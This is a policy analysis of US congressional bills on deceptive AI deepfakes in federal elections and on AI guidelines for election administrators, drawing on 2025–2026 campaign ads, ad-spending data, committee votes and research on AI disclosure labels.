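On 17 October 2025, during a government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm, posted a 30-second video on X and YouTube. In it, an AI version of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, grins and repeats "Every day gets better for us" (NPR, *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI*, 2025). The video had a small "AI generated" tag in one corner, and Schumer had said the words to the news outlet Punchbowl News, though no footage of it existed (WBUR, 2025). An NRSC spokeswoman said that "these are Chuck Schumer's own words", but the committee had invented the wide grin in the closing shot (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025).

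Schumer's seat is not up for election until 2028, but the ban would protect him if he already counted as a candidate for that race, as a party leader probably would. The NRSC exists to win Senate elections, so there is little doubt that it meant its deepfake to influence one. The tag might not help the NRSC much, because many viewers would miss it.

The hard question is whether the deception was material. Schumer did say the words in the video, so a viewer who took it for real footage would be wrong only about how he said them. The NRSC would argue that only the words matter to voters. Schumer would reply that a leader gloating on camera looks far worse than one making a tactical remark to a reporter. His argument seems slightly better, since the NRSC presumably made the video because a printed quotation would have had less effect. But he would have to prove his case by clear and convincing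 evidence, and a judge could easily rule against him.

Schumer would have had plenty of time to seek an injunction, because the midterms were more than a year away and the NRSC had published the video under its own name. But an injunction would have achieved little, because news programmes had already picked up the clip and the bill's exceptions would let them keep showing it if they made clear that its authenticity was in question.

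### James Talarico and the rewritten Bible

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was among the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms, as Javaid reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an early example from the NRSC, in which a computer-made Talarico stands before a Texas flag and recites social media posts that the real Talarico wrote years earlier. The words "AI-generated" appear on the screen. The fake Talarico also seems to comment on the posts, adding "So true. So true." The NRSC could repeat the defence it used for the Schumer video for the posts, but not for the added comment.

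The campaign of Talarico's Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, went further. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes a Paxton ad in which an AI-generated Talarico defaces a Bible with crayon and recites a creation story with a "non-binary" God and six genders. Paxton's campaign drew on real remarks but changed some of the wording and dropped some of the context, according to *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026).

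Paxton's campaign posted the ad on X. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Dems Lag in Senate Ad Spending* (2026) reports that Paxton spent almost nothing on ads between 8 and 27 September, while outside groups accounted for 82.5 percent of ad spending in the race. If the ad circulated as an unpaid post, only the candidate rule would apply.

Whether the ad would deceive a reasonable viewer is a close question. Walker calls it realistic. *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* (Rahmanan, 2026) treats its absurdity as the attraction, and notes that the fake Talarico illustrates his Bible with a portrait of himself wearing a crown. Few people would believe that a Senate candidate had filmed himself doing this, and Paxton could call it satire. But a viewer who knows the scene is fake may still believe that Talarico spoke the lines, especially because he had said something close to some of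 them. The bill's definition lists speech and conduct separately, so a court could find the words deceptive even if the crayon portrait is obviously a joke. An Ohio ad that Rahmanan also describes is easier to judge. It shows an artificial Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate, eating leftover cake as an unwelcome guest at a birthday party. Hardly anyone would mistake that for a real event, so the ban probably wouldn't cover it.

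Talarico knew whom to sue over Paxton's ad, which was out by 9 September, eight weeks before the election. But super PACs were also making AI ads about him, and an order against Paxton's campaign would not have bound groups that acted independently. He responded with his own ads instead. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes one in which he walks among television sets showing the attack ads and says he doesn't need AI because "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough". Talarico won, so he would have struggled to show a judge that the deepfakes had harmed him beyond the expense of replying.

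### Super PAC ads with and without labels

In Georgia, the Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC aligned with Senate Republicans, ran a series of deepfake ads showing Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, getting beauty treatments. The ads ridiculed his campaign's reported spending on hair and makeup. They did not disclose their use of AI, and Solender notes that Georgia law did not require them to. Ossoff said the ad "should come down immediately".

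Ossoff's case is probably the strongest of the 2026 examples here. The group's ads attacked a candidate, showed scenes that never happened, and carried no label to warn viewers. If the group paid to run them, as seems likely, both the advertising rule and the candidate rule would apply. The group's best defence would be that viewers understood the ads as mockery.

Ossoff might not have needed a judge. Once his lawyers had sent stations proof that a super PAC's ad was a deepfake, any station that kept airing it would have been distributing it knowingly. Stations may refuse super PAC ads, so many would probably have dropped it to avoid the risk. This approach would not work against a deepfake in a TV ad from Paxton's campaign, because stations may not censor a candidate's own ads.

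In Michigan, a super PAC called Front Line Action attacked Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, in an ad with a fabricated family photo that put him beside the podcaster Hasan Piker and four women in niqabs. Another scene shows El-Sayed playing a board game with cards such as "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". The group said the ad was based on his public statements and on records about him and his associates. The ad disclosed, on screen and aloud, that it was created "in whole or in part" with AI.

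This is much nastier than a picture of a senator getting a facial, but the ban would probably not cover it, because viewers who notice the disclosure have little reason to think the scenes are real. El-Sayed's best argument would be that "in part" doesn't tell viewers which parts are real. The board game is plainly staged, but an opposition researcher might actually find a family photo, so viewers could think the photo is real.

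A label that defeats a lawsuit over a deepfake may not undo the damage to the person depicted. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Walker that people who see footage of a public figure doing something bad may feel negatively about that person even if they recognise the footage as synthetic.

Some deepfakes may be too trivial for the ban to cover. In Kentucky, No Going Back PAC, a group supporting the Republican Ralph Alvarado for the House, ran an ad with several deepfakes of his Democratic opponent, Zach Dembo. Dembo said he had expected lies about his record but not his appearance. One of the deepfakes just shows him staring into the camera. The image is false, but a court might doubt that it would affect anyone's vote unless the AI had made him look sinister or ill.

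### Deepfakes the ban would not cover

Several prominent deepfakes of 2026 imitated candidates for governor. In a Pennsylvania ad by the Republican Stacy Garrity, an AI version of Governor Josh Shapiro said the ad was made with AI and then admitted to fast-tracking data centres after receiving $5 million in contributions. In New York, Bruce Blakeman's campaign showed Governor Kathy Hochul outside a police precinct as a man asked her, "Want some crack?" Shapiro and Hochul were not running for federal office, so neither could have sued under the bill.

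The ban would also not cover many fakes about voting itself. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026), quoting The Atlantic, describes tests in which several chatbots produced realistic photos of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox. Sharing such a picture in an unpaid post as proof of fraud would not break the ban, because the man isn't a candidate.

The ban would also leave gaps for foreign operations. The Iranian operatives whom OpenAI caught in October 2026 had used ChatGPT to write fabricated news stories, and the bill does not cover text. If they had made videos of candidates instead, the ban would have applied, but a candidate would have had to identify people in Iran and enforce an American judgment against them.

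That operation is also the most notable recent case with a known link to OpenAI's tools. The magician in the robocall case said he had used software from another company, ElevenLabs. Nobody appears to have publicly traced the Schumer, Talarico, Ossoff, El-Sayed or Dembo ads to OpenAI. This is weak evidence that its products were not involved, because campaigns rarely name their software. The checking tool OpenAI previewed in May was also for images, and these ads are videos.

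### How common AI ads were, and whether they worked

The best figures come from the same Wesleyan researchers, who follow news reports of AI ads, search for ads with AI disclaimers and check others that their staff flag as suspicious (Wesleyan Media Project, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). Spending estimates come from AdImpact, a company that tracks political ads. The researchers had found 33 ads worth about $20 million by late May, 164 worth just under $80 million by 4 September, and 220 worth $137 million by 11 October. After the election, Deck reported a final figure of $187 million from the journalism institute Poynter and said it was more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount (*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). That ratio is so large mainly because the 2024 estimate was only $50,000.

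These totals undercount AI ads because some uses of AI go unnoticed. Some of the growth may also reflect reporters and researchers looking harder. But the totals overstate how many ads the ban would affect, because they include any ad that AI generated or enhanced. One Blakeman ad, for example, features an AI-generated Tooth Fairy who can't afford to pay children in Hochul's New York, but it deceives nobody. The project has not published a count of the ads that would meet the bill's definition.

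In the September count, 69 percent of the ads had no AI disclaimer, and those ads accounted for 78 percent of the spending. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that the share without one had risen slightly by October, to above 70 percent. Goldin (2026) found in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that disclosure was often missing even where state law required it. Republican candidates and groups sponsored 80 percent of the ads in the September count, and Deck's post-election figure is 90 percent.

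AI ads were still a small part of the campaign. Advertisers had spent just under $3 billion on House, Senate and governor's races by 9 August, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026). Spending on the AI ads known in early September was less than 3 percent of that amount.

Unpaid deepfakes are much harder to count. Brookings reported that during the 2024 campaign, its own database and three others each held fewer than 100 examples of election-related AI content. A Purdue University team, which included posts by ordinary users, had collected just under 500 examples going back to 2017. Brookings considered even this collection far from representative.

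There is less evidence about the effects. Javaid concluded in a post-election review that AI ads did not sway voters, and Republicans, who ran most of them, did lose heavily. But the president was unpopular and voters were worried about the cost of living, so Republicans might have lost just as badly, or worse, without AI. Talarico won despite many deepfakes, but his victory doesn't show how many votes they lost or won him. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that such videos are better at attracting attention online, and perhaps donations, than at winning votes.

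Nate Persily of Stanford told Walker that the main harm is bad actors dismissing real recordings as fakes, not people being duped by fakes. The Deceptive AI Act would not help with that, because a candidate who falsely called a genuine recording a deepfake would not violate any part of it.

### Whether a court order could arrive in time

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, or within hours in an emergency, and the bill would move these cases ahead of ordinary ones. A candidate who knew whom to sue and had several weeks left could therefore get an order before election day. Talarico had about eight weeks after Paxton's Bible ad, and El-Sayed had about a month after Front Line Action's ad, which the group was already defending to CNN in early October.

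These cases would also be hard for a judge to decide quickly. Paxton would argue satire, and Front Line Action would point to its disclosure. Judges are wary of stopping political speech before they have heard both sides, and the losing side could ask an appeals court to suspend the order. The robocall case would have been much easier to win, but there were only two days left before the primary and no known defendant. A federal lawsuit against Kramer was still at an early stage in March 2025, fourteen months after the primary, when WMUR reported that it was moving forward.

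Even an injunction granted in the last week of the campaign would come too late to affect votes already cast. States must send ballots to military and overseas voters who have requested them at least 45 days before a federal election, which in 2026 meant 19 September. Many other people vote early or by mail in October.

The ban would therefore probably have more influence before a deepfake came out than afterwards. The NRSC, the Senate Leadership Fund and Paxton's campaign all have lawyers, known addresses and money to lose. They would most likely have kept using AI but added disclosures as prominent as Front Line Action's, or made the scenes too absurd for anyone to believe. Someone planning an anonymous robocall for the last weekend would have much less reason to change their plans.

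## What the Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act would require

The two operative sections of the Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act would require federal guidelines on AI for election offices and a study of AI in the 2024 elections. A county clerk whose cloned voice announces the wrong election day could not sue under the Deceptive AI Act, but the guidelines would give her federal advice.

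### Guidelines within 60 days

Klobuchar introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate with Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. The bill would give the EAC 60 days after enactment to write a report with voluntary guidelines on the use and risks of AI in running elections. The EAC would have to consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, but would not need NIST's agreement. It would then send the report to Congress and to state and local election offices, and publish it.

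Sixty days is very little time for the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) to write AI guidelines. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025) included plans for voluntary standards on election audits, and the agency was still collecting public comments on a draft the following April, according to an EAC newsletter. The AI guidelines could go faster because the bill doesn't require public comment, but the EAC would probably have to reuse a lot of existing advice.

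The guidelines must address four subjects, including the risks and benefits of using AI for election work. One such task is scheduling poll workers, which requires balancing the parties at each site, matching skills to tasks and separating people who can't work together. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *AI in Action* (2026), a guide based on election officials' experience, describes staff who gave an AI tool a spreadsheet of these constraints and got a usable schedule only after refining their instructions. In another case, an AI transcript of a meeting contained inappropriate words that nobody had spoken.

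The guidelines must also cover the cybersecurity risks that AI creates for election administration. For example, an attacker could use AI to write an email to an employee that appears to come from the chief lawyer of the state's top election official. Governing, a magazine about state and local government, describes a training exercise on this scenario in which the best responses were simple, such as checking the address or calling the sender back. The bill's wording is broad enough to also cover attacks on voter registration databases and careless use of AI by the election office itself, such as pasting voters' records into a chatbot.

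The federal guidelines would also cover how AI-generated information affects the sharing of accurate election information, and how offices should respond. For example, a chatbot might tell voters they can register on election day when registration in their state closed weeks earlier. The Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight* advises offices to establish themselves as a trusted source, monitor social media and report misinformation. The guidelines could usefully add whom to contact at an AI company when its chatbot gives the wrong date.

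The last subject is how AI-generated information can affect the spread of disinformation that undermines trust in elections. This would include a synthetic video of poll workers shredding ballots, as well as the clerk's cloned voice. The bill calls for advice on how offices should respond only under the previous subject. Read literally, it would let the EAC describe the ballot video as a problem without advising offices on what to do about it. The EAC would presumably give that advice anyway, since guidelines without it would be of little use.

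### A study with an expired deadline

The bill would also require the EAC, again consulting NIST, to study how people used AI in the 2024 federal elections and what effects it had. The study would have to cover how AI-generated information was shared and how election offices used AI. The EAC would then review the guidelines in light of the results and update them "as appropriate".

The bill sets a deadline of 31 July 2026 for the study. That date passed without the bill becoming law, so Congress would have to replace it. The sponsors had already postponed the deadline by almost nine months when they reintroduced the bill. The version that the Rules Committee sent to the full U.S. Senate in May 2024 had set it at 5 November 2025, a year after the presidential election. The sponsors could avoid changing it again by counting from the date of enactment, as the bill already does for the guidelines.

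If Congress passed the bill unchanged, the study would already be overdue, but the EAC would probably still have to do it, because courts don't usually treat a missed deadline as cancelling an agency's duty.

The subject of the study also needs updating. A study of the 2024 elections would have been timely that year, but it would now miss the far larger wave of AI advertising in 2026. The sponsors would need to add the midterms to the text and to the section's heading. They might also want to give the EAC a way to get evidence. The companies that run chatbots and social media platforms hold the best data on how AI-generated information spread, and the bill doesn't require them to share any of it.

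### What the bill leaves out

No election office would have to follow the guidelines. The bill places no duties on campaigns or AI companies and contains no penalties. It also provides no money for the EAC to write the reports or for election offices to act on them.

A stronger bill would also have needed to change the EAC's powers. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 (HAVA), which created the agency, lets it impose requirements on states in only two areas, both concerning voter registration law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026).

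Voluntary guidelines from the EAC can still matter a great deal. Its standards for voting machines are also voluntary, but most states now require federal certification before they adopt a machine (Stella, 2026, *Despite Trump’s efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency*). However, those standards get much of their force from a testing programme and state laws that refer to it, whereas no test would check whether a county followed the AI guidelines.

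### What the EAC already offers

The EAC has already published part of what the bill asks for. It announced an AI toolkit for election officials in 2023 and later added a basic security overview. Its *AI in Action* guide came out in March 2026, two months before OpenAI's endorsement. The guide's checklist starts with small, low-risk tasks, such as drafting internal memos, and warns against beginning with legal decisions. The EAC also tells staff to keep personal information and internal security plans out of AI tools, to verify dates and legal requirements, and to disclose AI use in materials for voters.

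The guide covers the bill's first subject fairly well, but it contains nothing on deepfakes and almost nothing on attackers who use AI. Election offices can get some of that advice elsewhere. The exercise described in Governing produced a seven-step checklist on AI threats, which went to every election official in the country, and the R Street Institute's *AI and Elections* points to an AI and elections clinic at Arizona State University. The bill's most useful addition would be federal advice on AI-assisted attacks and deepfakes, with technical help from NIST.

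Officials have asked for more help with AI, mostly with using it. At a meeting in April 2025, members of two EAC advisory boards named "Leveraging AI effectively" as a top priority, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Congressional Budget Justification Report, Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The agency responded that it was exploring guidance on responsible AI use. In June 2025, it appointed a chief AI officer, whose job is largely to manage AI within the agency. The EAC could therefore have written most of these guidelines without a new law, and may have been starting to do so.

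### Fewer staff and no commissioners

The EAC would have to do the work with a smaller staff. These figures come from its two budget reports and exclude grants to states. The federal fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Full-time staff | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025, actual | 83 | $27.72 million |
| 2026, president's request | 60 | $17 million |
| 2026, approved by Congress | 68 | $23.86 million |
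| 2027, president's request | 68 | $23.86 million |

Congress cut the EAC's budget by 14 percent for 2026, less than the president wanted, and the agency lost 15 positions. The 2026 budget included $1.5 million for NIST's election work. House Republicans then proposed cutting the EAC's budget by almost 30 percent in 2027, according to Representative Steny Hoyer, a Democrat quoted in the Kiowa County Press' *Congress weighs cuts to states’ already ‘insufficient’ election security dollars*.

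The EAC developed more than 20 new resources for election officials in 2025, so a staff shortage alone would not stop it from producing one more report. A study of AI across a national election would be harder because it would need original research, and the agency's spending on outside contractors fell from $8.9 million to a planned $6.4 million in 2026.

The bigger problem is that the EAC has no commissioners left to approve the guidelines. One of its four commissioners, Donald Palmer, resigned at the end of April 2026. On 9 July President Trump fired the two Democrats, Thomas Hicks and Benjamin Hovland, and the remaining Republican, Christy McCormick, resigned (Nextgov/FCW, *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms*, 2026). Under HAVA, the agency needs three commissioners' votes to act, and it had exactly three commissioners when OpenAI endorsed the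 bill in May.

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Operations in the Absence of Commissioners* (2026) lists new policies and final HAVA reports among the things the agency cannot adopt. Staff may draft reports for future commissioners to consider. They can also continue the agency's work as a clearinghouse for good practice, so they could perhaps publish another informal guide like *AI in Action*. But the bill requires guidelines from the commission itself. Staff could argue that the three-vote rule doesn't apply, because it covers actions under HAVA and the bill would not amend HAVA. Relying on that argument would be risky, because their own authority comes from policies that the commissioners adopted.

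The EAC still had no commissioners as of 9 October, though Stella reported that day that certification and training were continuing. The president must nominate new commissioners and the Senate must confirm them. The agency has lacked a quorum twice before, for just over four years from December 2010 and for eleven months from March 2018, and the Congressional Research Service notes delays in both its standards for voting machines and its accreditation of testing laboratories. If Congress passed the bill while the EAC lacked a quorum, the agency would almost certainly miss the 60-day deadline. Congress could avoid this by giving the job to NIST or to the EAC's executive director.

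### OpenAI's reason for supporting the bill

OpenAI's only stated reason for supporting the bill was the increased cyber capabilities of frontier models, but cybersecurity is just one of the bill's four subjects. When the sponsors reintroduced the bill in July 2025, Senator Amy Klobuchar instead began with disinformation about voting, according to her office's *Klobuchar, Collins & Kelly Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide AI Guidelines*.

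The concern is reasonable. A month before OpenAI's post, the Brennan Center's *Election Officials Have Been Preparing for AI Cyberattacks* (2026) discussed reports that Claude Mythos, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, could find software flaws that the most experienced experts would miss. The Brennan Center thought this made an existing risk more urgent, and credited election officials with a decade of progress on security.

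Election offices were also losing federal help. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the main federal agency for protecting election systems from cyberattacks, had cut back its election work. Palmer testified in May 2026 that the EAC had expanded some of its services in response. In a Brennan Center survey, 75 percent of local election officials said their state or local government had provided nothing to make up for the federal cuts. Election offices might welcome better advice, but many would struggle to pay for what it recommended.

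The bill is poorly suited to a threat that changes as quickly as the one OpenAI described. It requires one set of guidelines and one review, and the review depends on a study of the 2024 elections. It would not require the EAC to revise its advice when more capable models came out. The guidelines would be due before the midterms only if the bill became law by 3 September, and in late May it was still in committee.

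OpenAI may have a commercial motive for supporting the bill, since it announced its support alongside an offer of cybersecurity tools to voting-system makers. But the bill would not directly create a sale for OpenAI. It contains no money for buying software and recommends no products, and its guidelines are for election offices, not the manufacturers who received the offer. OpenAI also offered access to the tools for free, but it did not promise to keep it free, and free access can lead to paid contracts.

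An indirect benefit is more plausible. In *AI in Action*, the U.S. Election Assistance Commission already tells offices to use "paid, workplace accounts for sensitive work". If official guidelines repeated that advice and persuaded more offices to adopt AI, AI vendors would gain customers, and OpenAI would probably get some of them. But most election offices have little money, and guidelines that also had to explain the risks could deter some of them.

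OpenAI has a commercial interest in the bill, but probably a small one, and there is no direct evidence that it explains the endorsement. That interest would look more important if OpenAI pushed for guidelines that recommended AI-based defences, or began charging election authorities for access now that the midterms are over.

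## The bills in Congress and the proposals OpenAI did not name

Earlier versions of both bills that OpenAI endorsed in 2026 had got further in Congress in 2024. Klobuchar introduced the first version of the Deceptive AI Act on 12 September 2023, and Microsoft endorsed it shortly afterwards, according to Tech Policy Press, months before OpenAI did. In March 2024 she introduced the first Election Administrators Act, with Susan Collins, and a disclaimer bill, the AI Transparency in Elections Act, with Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican. As chair of the Senate Rules Committee, Klobuchar put all three on its agenda on 15 May 2024.

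### The committee votes of 15 May 2024

Published accounts of the votes conflict, and the official records don't show which are correct. Neither the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2024) nor the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's *Review of Legislative Activity During the 118th Congress* (2025) gives tallies. The *Daily Digest* lists all three bills as "ordered favorably reported", each with a replacement text.

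The best available vote counts come from the press. Roll Call's *Senate Rules advances three AI election bills* (2024) reports that the committee passed the Deceptive AI Act 9–2, the disclaimer bill 9–2 and the Election Administrators Act 11–0. Democracy Docket's *Senate Committee Advances Bills Ensuring AI Does Not Impact Security of 2024* (2024) and The Verge's *Senate committee passes three bills to safeguard elections from AI* (Feiner, 2024) give the same counts. The law firm Akin Gump reported instead that the Deceptive AI Act passed unanimously and the Election Administrators Act 9–2. It almost certainly swapped the two votes, because the committee's senior Republican, Deb Fischer of Nebraska, spoke against the Deceptive AI Act and for the Election Administrators Act.

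The 9–2 vote makes the ban look more popular than it was. The committee had nine Democrats and eight Republicans, and Roll Call describes the vote as party-line, so every Democrat voted yes and the only two Republicans counted voted no. Democracy Docket reports that the count left out absent senators who voted by proxy, including Mitch McConnell and Ted Cruz, both opposed. Under the committee's rules, absent members can record a position, but only members who are present can vote to send a bill to the full Senate. At least four of the eight Republicans opposed the ban, and none is known to have supported it. Its Republican co-sponsors, such as Josh Hawley of Missouri and Collins, did not sit on the committee.

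Fischer called the ban and the disclaimer bill "over-inclusive" and said they would reach beyond deepfakes to speech that had never been regulated. She objected in particular that the ban would restrict unpaid political speech, and said there was "no precedent" for doing so in fifty years of federal campaign finance law. She also argued that states should regulate their own elections, and that existing state laws on fraud and defamation might get a false ad removed faster than a federal process would.

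Her point about unpaid speech fairly describes the candidate rule. Her argument about speed is weaker, because candidates could sue without waiting for the FEC and could still use state law. On states' rights, Klobuchar answered that the bills covered only federal elections and did not change states' rules for their own elections.

In *Senators Advance Three Election-Related AI Bills Out of Committee* (2024), the law firm Mintz predicted that Congress could agree on reports and non-binding guidelines but was unlikely to pass anything more prescriptive. Even the guidelines did not pass.

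### Two objections on the Senate floor

On 31 July 2024, less than 100 days before the election, Klobuchar asked the full Senate to pass the ban and the disclaimer bill by unanimous consent. This procedure passes a bill immediately, without a recorded vote, unless a senator objects. Fischer objected to both.

According to the Congressional Record, she objected to the ban on free-speech grounds and said that it recycled parts of the For the People Act, a large Democratic elections bill that Republicans had opposed, and was broad enough to cover ads made with commonly used editing programs. Klobuchar replied that Democratic and Republican lawyers had drafted it together and that Hawley would not have put his name to a radical bill. She pointed to the 18 states that had passed laws on AI in elections, including her own state, Minnesota, which had banned deepfakes of candidates in the 90 days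 before an election. She thought only one legislator had voted against the Minnesota ban.

Klobuchar named OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce as supporters of the ban. She said such companies wanted to be able to tell users that "there is a law that says we have to take it down". But the bill contains no such requirement, so if she described their motive correctly, the companies were backing it partly for something it wouldn't give them.

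She left the Election Administrators Act out of her requests that day, even though Fischer had supported it in committee and it was the most likely of the three to pass without an objection.

Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had spoken strongly for the ban and the disclaimer bill and could have scheduled ordinary votes on them. But that would have required 60 votes to end debate and days of floor time on bills that might still fail. Neither bill got a floor vote before that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. The Senate Committee on Rules and Administration marked all three bills "obviated" in its review.

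### No movement since 2025

When Klobuchar reintroduced the ban in March 2025 and the guidelines bill in July, Republicans controlled the Senate and she no longer chaired the committee. McConnell was the new chairman, and Cruz and Fischer were still Republican members (Senate Committee on Rules and Administration, *Full Committee Business Meeting*, 2025). McConnell had voted against the ban the year before.

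OpenAI's second endorsement was unlikely to improve the bill's chances. When OpenAI backed the earlier version in May 2024, the bill's sponsor ran the committee and had already scheduled a vote. When it backed nearly the same text in May 2026, an opponent of the bill ran the committee, and Republican groups were producing most of the AI ads for an election five months away. McConnell is not known to have opposed the guidelines bill, so its lack of progress is harder to explain. It may have been too minor for the committee to spend time on.

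The House version of the ban, H.R. 5272, followed in September 2025. It replaced a 2024 companion bill led by Derek Kilmer, a Washington Democrat who has since left Congress, and Tony Gonzales, a Texas Republican. A companion bill can save time later, but it doesn't help a stalled Senate bill advance.

As of early December 2026, S. 1213, S. 2346 and H.R. 5272 all still appear to be in committee. They will lapse when this Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027. The sponsors could attach one of them to a larger bill that has to pass before then, but there is no sign of anyone trying.

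### The disclaimer bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024* (2024) would have let AI-made political ads run as long as they carried a notice. As Klobuchar and Murkowski introduced it, the bill covers ads in almost any medium, including the internet, that do one of the following:

- expressly support or oppose a federal candidate
- mention or imitate a candidate between 120 days before a primary and the general election
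- ask for campaign contributions

If such an ad contained an image, audio clip or video that generative AI had created or materially altered, it would need a "clear and conspicuous" statement to that effect. Cropping, colour correction and other minor changes would be exempt unless they gave a reasonable person a fundamentally different understanding of the material.

The bill also specifies how advertisers can comply. On an image, the notice has to be permanent, and its letters are large enough if they are at least the size of most of the ad's text. In audio, a spoken notice at the beginning or end has to last at least four seconds, name whoever paid for the ad and state that they "used artificial intelligence to generate the contents of this communication". A video needs the spoken notice and a written one that stays on screen throughout. These formats are a "safe harbor", so another kind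 of notice might also be acceptable, but a cautious campaign would probably copy them.

The FEC would enforce the rule with fines of up to $50,000 per ad, depending on how widely the ad had circulated and whether the sponsor had broken the rule before. Two provisions seem designed to speed up an agency known for its delays. An advertiser who failed to answer a complaint in time would be treated as admitting the facts alleged in it, and a complainant could sue the FEC for inaction after 45 days instead of the usual 120.

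Fischer objected to this bill on the floor too. In the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3875* (2024), she compared it to the Honest Ads Act and the DISCLOSE Act, two earlier disclosure bills that had failed because, she said, they burdened free speech. Klobuchar hoped for a compromise that autumn on at least the disclaimers, but none followed.

OpenAI appears never to have taken a public position on the disclaimer bill. When Klobuchar discussed the bill on the floor that July, she cited support from more than 40 security experts and current and former officials, but no company. It's unclear whether anyone reintroduced the bill after 2024. If nobody did, OpenAI could not have added it to its 2026 endorsements, but that would not explain why it left the bill out in 2024.

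The burden on OpenAI is not a convincing explanation either, because whoever paid for the ad would have to add the notice, and the bill would impose no more requirements on AI developers than the ban does.

### Whether to ban deepfakes or label them

Klobuchar meant the ban for "the worst of the worst" and disclaimers for everything else, particularly parody. Her example was a video Elon Musk had shared a few days earlier, in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice said things Harris had never said. Klobuchar accepted that the ban would not cover the video, since it was a parody, but she thought people who heard only a few sentences might believe it.

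Campaign ads from 2025 and 2026 show how the ban and the disclaimer bill would differ. The ban would probably allow the Ohio ad with Sherrod Brown and the leftover cake, but the disclaimer bill would require a notice on it. The Senate Leadership Fund's unlabelled ads of Jon Ossoff would probably violate both, while Front Line Action's labelled ad about Abdul El-Sayed would probably comply with both. The ban has no time limit, but the disclaimer bill would cover the NRSC's ad with a fake Schumer only if it expressly asked for votes or money, because the ad came out more than a year before the midterms and three years before Schumer's own seat was up.

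The ban would also cover unpaid posts, while the disclaimer bill seems to be written for paid advertising. For example, the disclaimer bill's spoken notice has a blank for the name of the person who paid. That bill would probably not require a supporter who posted a cloned voice for free to label it.

A disclaimer rule is much easier to follow than a ban, because a campaign's lawyer can measure the size of the letters and time the voice-over, but can only guess whether a judge would find an ad materially deceptive. It also keeps the ad available to voters, which matters to people who think the government should not decide which political messages they may see. But this means the deepfake keeps running. The rule would also do little to stop someone like Steven Kramer, since a person using a robocall to fool voters would leave the notice out.

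Enforcement is the disclaimer bill's biggest weakness. Unlike the ban, it does not let candidates sue, so enforcement would have depended on the FEC, which had no quorum throughout the 2026 campaign. The fines also might not have worried large advertisers much. Spending averaged roughly $620,000 per AI ad, based on the Wesleyan Media Project's October figures, and the maximum fine would be about 8 percent of that.

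### Experiments on labels

A disclaimer rule depends on viewers discounting a video when they know it is fake. Research so far suggests they do so only partly.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), by the psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, is the most direct test. In three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, they showed people a deepfake of someone apparently confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some participants first saw a warning, either a general one or one about that specific video. Most participants still relied on the video when judging the person, including many who had seen the specific warning and believed it. The fake confessions are much like what the makers of many attack ads try to fabricate, but the samples were small and the participants were not judging politicians they already had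 opinions about, so the effect in an election could be larger or smaller.

Labels may also affect a different candidate from the one lawmakers intended. In *Artificial Intelligence Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates* (2024), Scott Babwah Brennen and colleagues at New York University showed about 1,000 Americans ads from invented candidates, some with AI disclaimers based on state laws. The disclaimers lowered people's opinion of the candidate who had made the ad, especially if it was an attack ad, but did little to change their opinion of the candidate under attack. Labels could therefore deter campaigns from using AI, but they wouldn't do much to help the candidate under attack once the ad was out.

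Labels may also make people doubt things that are true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in two online experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain (*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, 2024). An "AI-generated" label made people rate headlines as less accurate whether or not they were true, though the effect was only about a third as large as that of labeling them false. The experiments tested headlines rather than videos, so they are only indirect evidence about campaign ads. Still, they point to a problem with the disclaimer bill, which would put the same notice on a fabricated confession and on an accurate claim with an AI-made illustration.

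This evidence doesn't make a strong case for the ban, because nobody has tested whether the ban would work. But the first experiment in particular suggests that a disclaimer can't replace a way to get the most damaging deepfakes taken down.

### What the FEC and the FCC have done

Without a new law, two agencies have applied old ones to AI.

FECA already prohibits "fraudulent misrepresentation". A candidate, or someone working for one, may not pretend to speak for an opponent or another party on a matter that damages them, and nobody may pretend to represent a candidate or party to raise money. In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned the FEC for a rule stating that the prohibition covers deceptive AI ads. In September 2024 the FEC declined to write a new rule but published an interpretation that the prohibition applies regardless of the technology used.

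This was a sensible reading of the statute, but it changed little. Except in fundraising, the prohibition doesn't bind super PACs or ordinary people who act independently. An attack ad in which a fake version of the opponent speaks may also fall outside it if the ad names its real sponsor, because the sponsor isn't pretending to be the opponent.

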